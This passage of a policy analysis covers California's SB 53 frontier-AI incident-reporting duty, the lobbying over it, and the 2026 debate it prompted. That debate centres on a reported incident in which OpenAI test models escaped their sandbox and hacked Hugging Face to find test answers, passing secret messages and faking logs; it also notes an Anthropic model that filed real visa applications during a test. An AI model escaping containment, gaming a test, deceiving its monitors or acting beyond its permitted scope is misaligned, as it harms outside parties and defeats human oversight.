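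On the right to correct violations, the September text was worse for the associations than the July amendments. Those amendments, which Wiener accepted, gave a company 30 days to fix a first violation if it was unknowing and created no material risk, and capped the fine for such violations at $10,000. Another tier allowed fines of up to $10 million for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations. The September text dropped the grace period and replaced the tiers with the single $1 million maximum. This greatly reduced the largest possible fine but could increase the fine for an innocent late report, although the penalty must still reflect the violation's severity.

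The associations' complaint about modified models is stronger. SB 1047 had limited its reporting duty to copies that the developer controlled, while SB 53 covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, without that limit. The associations said in July that a company could not feasibly report on systems it doesn't run. Even if a developer has to report only what it discovers, and so has no duty to monitor every copy, it may still have to report a death involving someone else's modified version if it reads about it in the news. The text could have been clearer on this.

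They also told the committee that SB 53 focused on powerful models only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. This is wrong for incident reporting, because the duty covers every frontier developer and only the fine depends on revenue.

The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. In its letter, the group criticised a $100 million threshold for computing costs from an earlier draft and argued that detailed safety plans would burden startups. The July committee analysis and the September floor analysis both repeated the outdated complaint about the threshold. The passages that staff quoted from the letter don't mention the reporting duty.

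### OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz

None of these three companies appears in the committee's September list of supporters and opponents. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote directly to Newsom on 11 August, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The next day, OpenAI (2025) repeated the request in a post and warned against a "patchwork of state rules".

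Neither document names SB 53 or discusses incident reporting, but the proposal would still have affected reporting, because a company could have met California's requirements by signing up to other standards. The September text contains a limited version of the idea. It applies only to incident reporting and recognises federal standards about as strict as California's, but no European ones. Wiener added it after OpenAI's letter, which may have prompted the change, but the trade associations were also pressing him for changes, and nothing shows whose request he was answering.

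After the signing, OpenAI said it was pleased California had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government". It was probably referring to the provision on federal standards. If so, this was the closest OpenAI came in 2025 to commenting on the reporting duty.

Before Newsom signed SB 53, a Meta spokesperson told reporters that it was a step towards balanced regulation, with room for improvement. After the signing, the company called it a positive step. In September, two Andreessen Horowitz executives argued that many state AI bills risked breaching the constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce. After Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, said it had some thoughtful provisions for startups but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI. None of these remarks concerns incident reporting.

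### Why Newsom signed

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047. He said that California could protect its communities while the AI industry continued to thrive, and that the bill "strikes that balance". He also presented it as a first for the nation and a way to build public trust in a fast-changing technology.

SB 53 met some of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 better than others. He had asked for an evidence-based law, and Wiener built SB 53 on the report by Newsom's experts. He had also complained that SB 1047 singled out the largest models, and SB 53 still does, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The yearly review by the Department of Technology may have reassured him, or he may have minded the threshold less because the duties attached to it were lighter.

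Newsom's announcement listed the new channel for reporting incidents to Cal OES under the heading of safety. His veto message had not mentioned reporting, so this is the first sign that he counted it among a bill's merits.

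## SB 53's first test in 2026 and the positions that changed

Developers have had to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES since 1 January 2026. SB 53's whistleblower protections and its duty to publish safety frameworks took effect the same day (CalMatters, 2025). Because the reports are confidential, the public will probably learn little about them until Cal OES publishes its first anonymised yearly summary, due on 1 January 2027.

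### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

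OpenAI then chose to let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and their work produced the fullest outside account of the incident. In late August METR reported that the AI agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI limited the review to 18 days of activity, although it acknowledged detecting something irregular as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

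### The August hearing

On 10 August the Assembly's privacy committee and its select committee on cybersecurity held a joint hearing they had scheduled before the news broke. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

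That is a fair defence of a narrow reporting duty in general, since an emergency office has little use for reports of every phishing email sent to an AI company. But it is less convincing as a reason to leave out this incident, in which the developer's own models carried out the attack and the developer took days to realise it.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She added that no company had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident, though she may have meant the ones that decide which companies the law covers. If the first yearly summary, due in January, contains no incidents, legislators will struggle to tell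 whether nothing reportable happened or companies failed to report it.

Bauer-Kahan also complained that a loss of control counted only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. She overstated the bar, because a single injury from a loss of control is enough under the enacted text. But she was right that the law leaves a gap, since a cyberattack can do great damage without injuring anyone.

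The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff briefing for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarised reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception by a model, the only one of SB 53's tests that the July incident might have met.

### The incident under three versions of the duty

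The table applies SB 1047 and the July 2025 draft and enacted version of SB 53 to what the public knows about the incident. It assumes the models were large enough for all three to cover them.

| Kind of event | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or unauthorised access to, model weights | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| A model acts on its own, or its developer loses control of it | Probably, if the event raised the risk of critical harm | Probably, if Hugging Face's losses count as damage to property | No, because it injured nobody |
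| Safety controls fail critically | Yes, if the event raised the risk of critical harm | No such test | No such test |
| A model deceives its developer | No such test | Probably, given the faked logs | Uncertain |
| A disaster actually happens | No | No | No |
| Deadline and recipient | 72 hours, Attorney General | 15 days, Attorney General | 15 days, Cal OES |

The models attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack, and the controls meant to contain them failed. Under SB 1047, OpenAI could have replied that its staff had asked for hacking, but they had asked for it inside a closed test.

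It is harder to say whether the event "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, as SB 1047 required. The better view is that the risk did rise for those few days, because a model able to hack is more dangerous with unsupervised access to the internet than without it. OpenAI could have argued that the incident only revealed a risk, since the models were just as good at hacking the day before they got out. It is less clear whether the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage rose, because the models were looking for test answers and Hugging Face doesn't run infrastructure such as power stations.

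Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right, but if he meant the bill's four kinds of event, having four doesn't show that the incident was covered, because all of them were subject to the same condition about risk.

A shorter deadline would have made little difference to the disclosure of the July attack. If OpenAI traced the attack to its own test on 19 July, SB 1047 would have required a report by 22 July, and SB 53's 15-day deadline would have been 3 August. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, before either deadline.

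If the irregular activity in May already gave OpenAI reason to believe that its controls had failed badly, SB 1047's reporting period could have begun weeks before anything happened to Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that it was an open question what OpenAI knew and when.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 fits the incident best. It covered a loss of control that damaged someone's rights in money or property. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in to its servers, but a court might have had to decide whether the cost of investigating and repairing it counts as such damage. The draft also covered any deception a model used to get around its developer's monitoring, without requiring a link to catastrophe, and faked activity logs look like a good example.

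Wiener had removed the property-damage route and added the link to catastrophe by September 2025. For this incident, those changes probably reduced reporting to the state more than Newsom's veto did.

Wiener had also agreed to require developers to report when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds, but that requirement was later dropped. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Under the dropped requirement, OpenAI would have had to tell the state.

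Three of SB 53's four tests for whether an incident must be reported require actual harm of a kind or on a scale that did not occur in July, so only the fourth, which concerns deception, could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through each part of that test in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the legal think tank LawAI, and concluded that it was unclear whether the law covered the incident.

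The test first requires a model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena were writing in July, when nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's finding about the logs makes this requirement much easier to satisfy. Snow gave Cal OES's view on 10 August, before METR published that finding.

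The deception must also happen "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading of the exception is too broad. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, which is not obviously the same as testing whether a model will deceive the people running it. OpenAI could still argue that turning off the safety filters invites a model to get around whatever is in its way. But accepting that argument would let developers exclude almost any misbehaviour that happened during a test.

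The most difficult part is the last, which requires that the manner of the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the July incident was a long way from a catastrophe. But the law's list of catastrophic risks includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, and about 700 agents carried out such an attack. A reasonable lawyer could advise a company to report or not to report, although not reporting looks safer for the company than it should.

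Attorney General Rob Bonta, not Cal OES, decides on enforcement, and he has announced an investigation into the hack. Adopting New York's 72-hour deadline wouldn't solve the problem, because New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California.

Even if OpenAI had been required to report the incident, the state would not have learned much. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. They said the useful details are how hard the test environment was to escape, how OpenAI noticed, and whether there had been earlier warnings. They wanted the law to cover model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, and to let officials demand details afterwards. They thought a few incidents need an urgent response but many, including ones like this, could wait. That gives some support to Anthropic's 2024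 complaint that a 72-hour deadline was too short, provided that companies have to report such incidents at all.

### OpenAI's request and the replies to it

On 21 August OpenAI became the first major AI lab to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

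Three weeks later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer explained the company's view of disclosure in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that when a model breaks into another organisation's protected systems during development, the developer should promptly notify that organisation in writing. He also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, and said OpenAI was still working out which ones.

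This is a large change for a company that opposed SB 1047 outright, but a smaller one on reporting to California. Under a duty to notify victims, Hugging Face would have received a letter identifying its attacker, but Cal OES might still have received nothing. The research organisation GovAI noted in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that OpenAI did notify European Union authorities of the incident.

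Lehane also endorsed four California bills then on their way to Newsom. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. Newsom signed both in September. The other two concern children's use of chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. As Lehane described them, none of the four changes what a developer must tell Cal OES. Outside assessors may well find incidents a company has missed, but the company would report them to the state only if they met SB 53's existing definition.

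Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Fortune that OpenAI's proposals would push costs onto smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition. He accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. His objection is somewhat persuasive against constant monitoring, which OpenAI itself said had required substantial engineering work, but much less so against reporting, which costs a company very little until something goes wrong. Lehane wanted national safety requirements to apply only to a handful of well-resourced labs.

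Calvin said he welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers. But he called OpenAI's description of itself as a supporter of SB 53 "a little funny" given how the company had behaved in 2025. On 3 August, 18 days before OpenAI's request, Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents.

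Anthropic's position is less clear. Kyla Guru, who manages its policy on cyber threats, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems. When Bauer-Kahan asked about the gaps in SB 53, Guru raised the question of whether to lower the threshold at which the law applies. But she had just said that she worked on the technical side and a colleague would follow up on policy, so her answer is weak evidence of what Anthropic wants.

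Wiener's emphasis changed over the summer. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was a strong law and that he had worked hard with Newsom on a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. By September he was saying that events had proved the critics of SB 1047 wrong. The two views are compatible, but he has said less about narrowing SB 53 himself.

Mission Local also contacted the House Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing it, and most of the others declined to comment or didn't reply. Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate the training method he blamed for the incident. That is a reason to prefer federal regulation, but not a reason for California to go without a report in the meantime.

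### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

A spokesperson for Newsom defended his record by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true of the reporting duty, because the law's yearly review doesn't cover the definition of an incident.

On 18 September, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which directed the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and outside experts and send him recommendations by 16 November. Among other things, the agency was to recommend how to update the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) noted that Newsom was also reviving the "kill switch" from SB 1047,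 which he had vetoed, and that the recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session.

The order did not change the reporting duty, but it is the clearest evidence so far of Newsom's view of it. He had signed a narrower duty than the one he vetoed, and he was now asking how to widen it to cover an event that his own emergency office had said was not reportable. His request also suggests that the legislature had not adopted a wider definition before its session ended.

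On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report on SB 53. Scott Singer was the lead writer, and his co-authors included Ziosi and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's Working Group while he was Carnegie's president and has since moved to Anthropic. *Trust but Verify* called the law a critical first step. It said that California would need to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents, and that deciding how to sort this information was one of the state's important early choices. This fits the Working Group's advice to start with a narrow definition and widen it as evidence came in. But the evidence came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers, because the definition was too narrow to ensure that the state's own system would collect it.

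Newsom released the agency's recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists among them expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The summary does not give a new definition of an incident or a new deadline.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, urged Newsom and the legislature to act immediately. He and the other advocates were praising the plan as a whole, and expanded reporting was one of its less dramatic items. Until the legislature passes a new law, developers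 must report to Cal OES only the incidents that meet the 2025 definition.

### Federal reporting

The federal government has started on its own reporting system. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website when it should have filled in a practice form. The White House's AI task force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026) recounted in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training.

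None of these steps overrides California's reporting duty by itself. That would ordinarily take an act of Congress or a federal regulation with the force of law. Michael's process could still matter if it produces a federal standard strict enough for Cal OES to accept in place of California's rules, which SB 53 allows. Voluntary advice on responding to incidents would probably not be enough unless it also set a standard for reporting them.

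Congress could go further and replace state reporting laws. The Next Web reported in August that Congress was deadlocked on AI while the Trump administration was trying to stop states from acting alone. Newsom wants any federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", which would leave California free to require more. Lehane wrote that states should keep acting until Congress does and that Congress could then adopt their common rules nationally. He did not say whether a company that reports to the federal government should still have to report to Cal OES.
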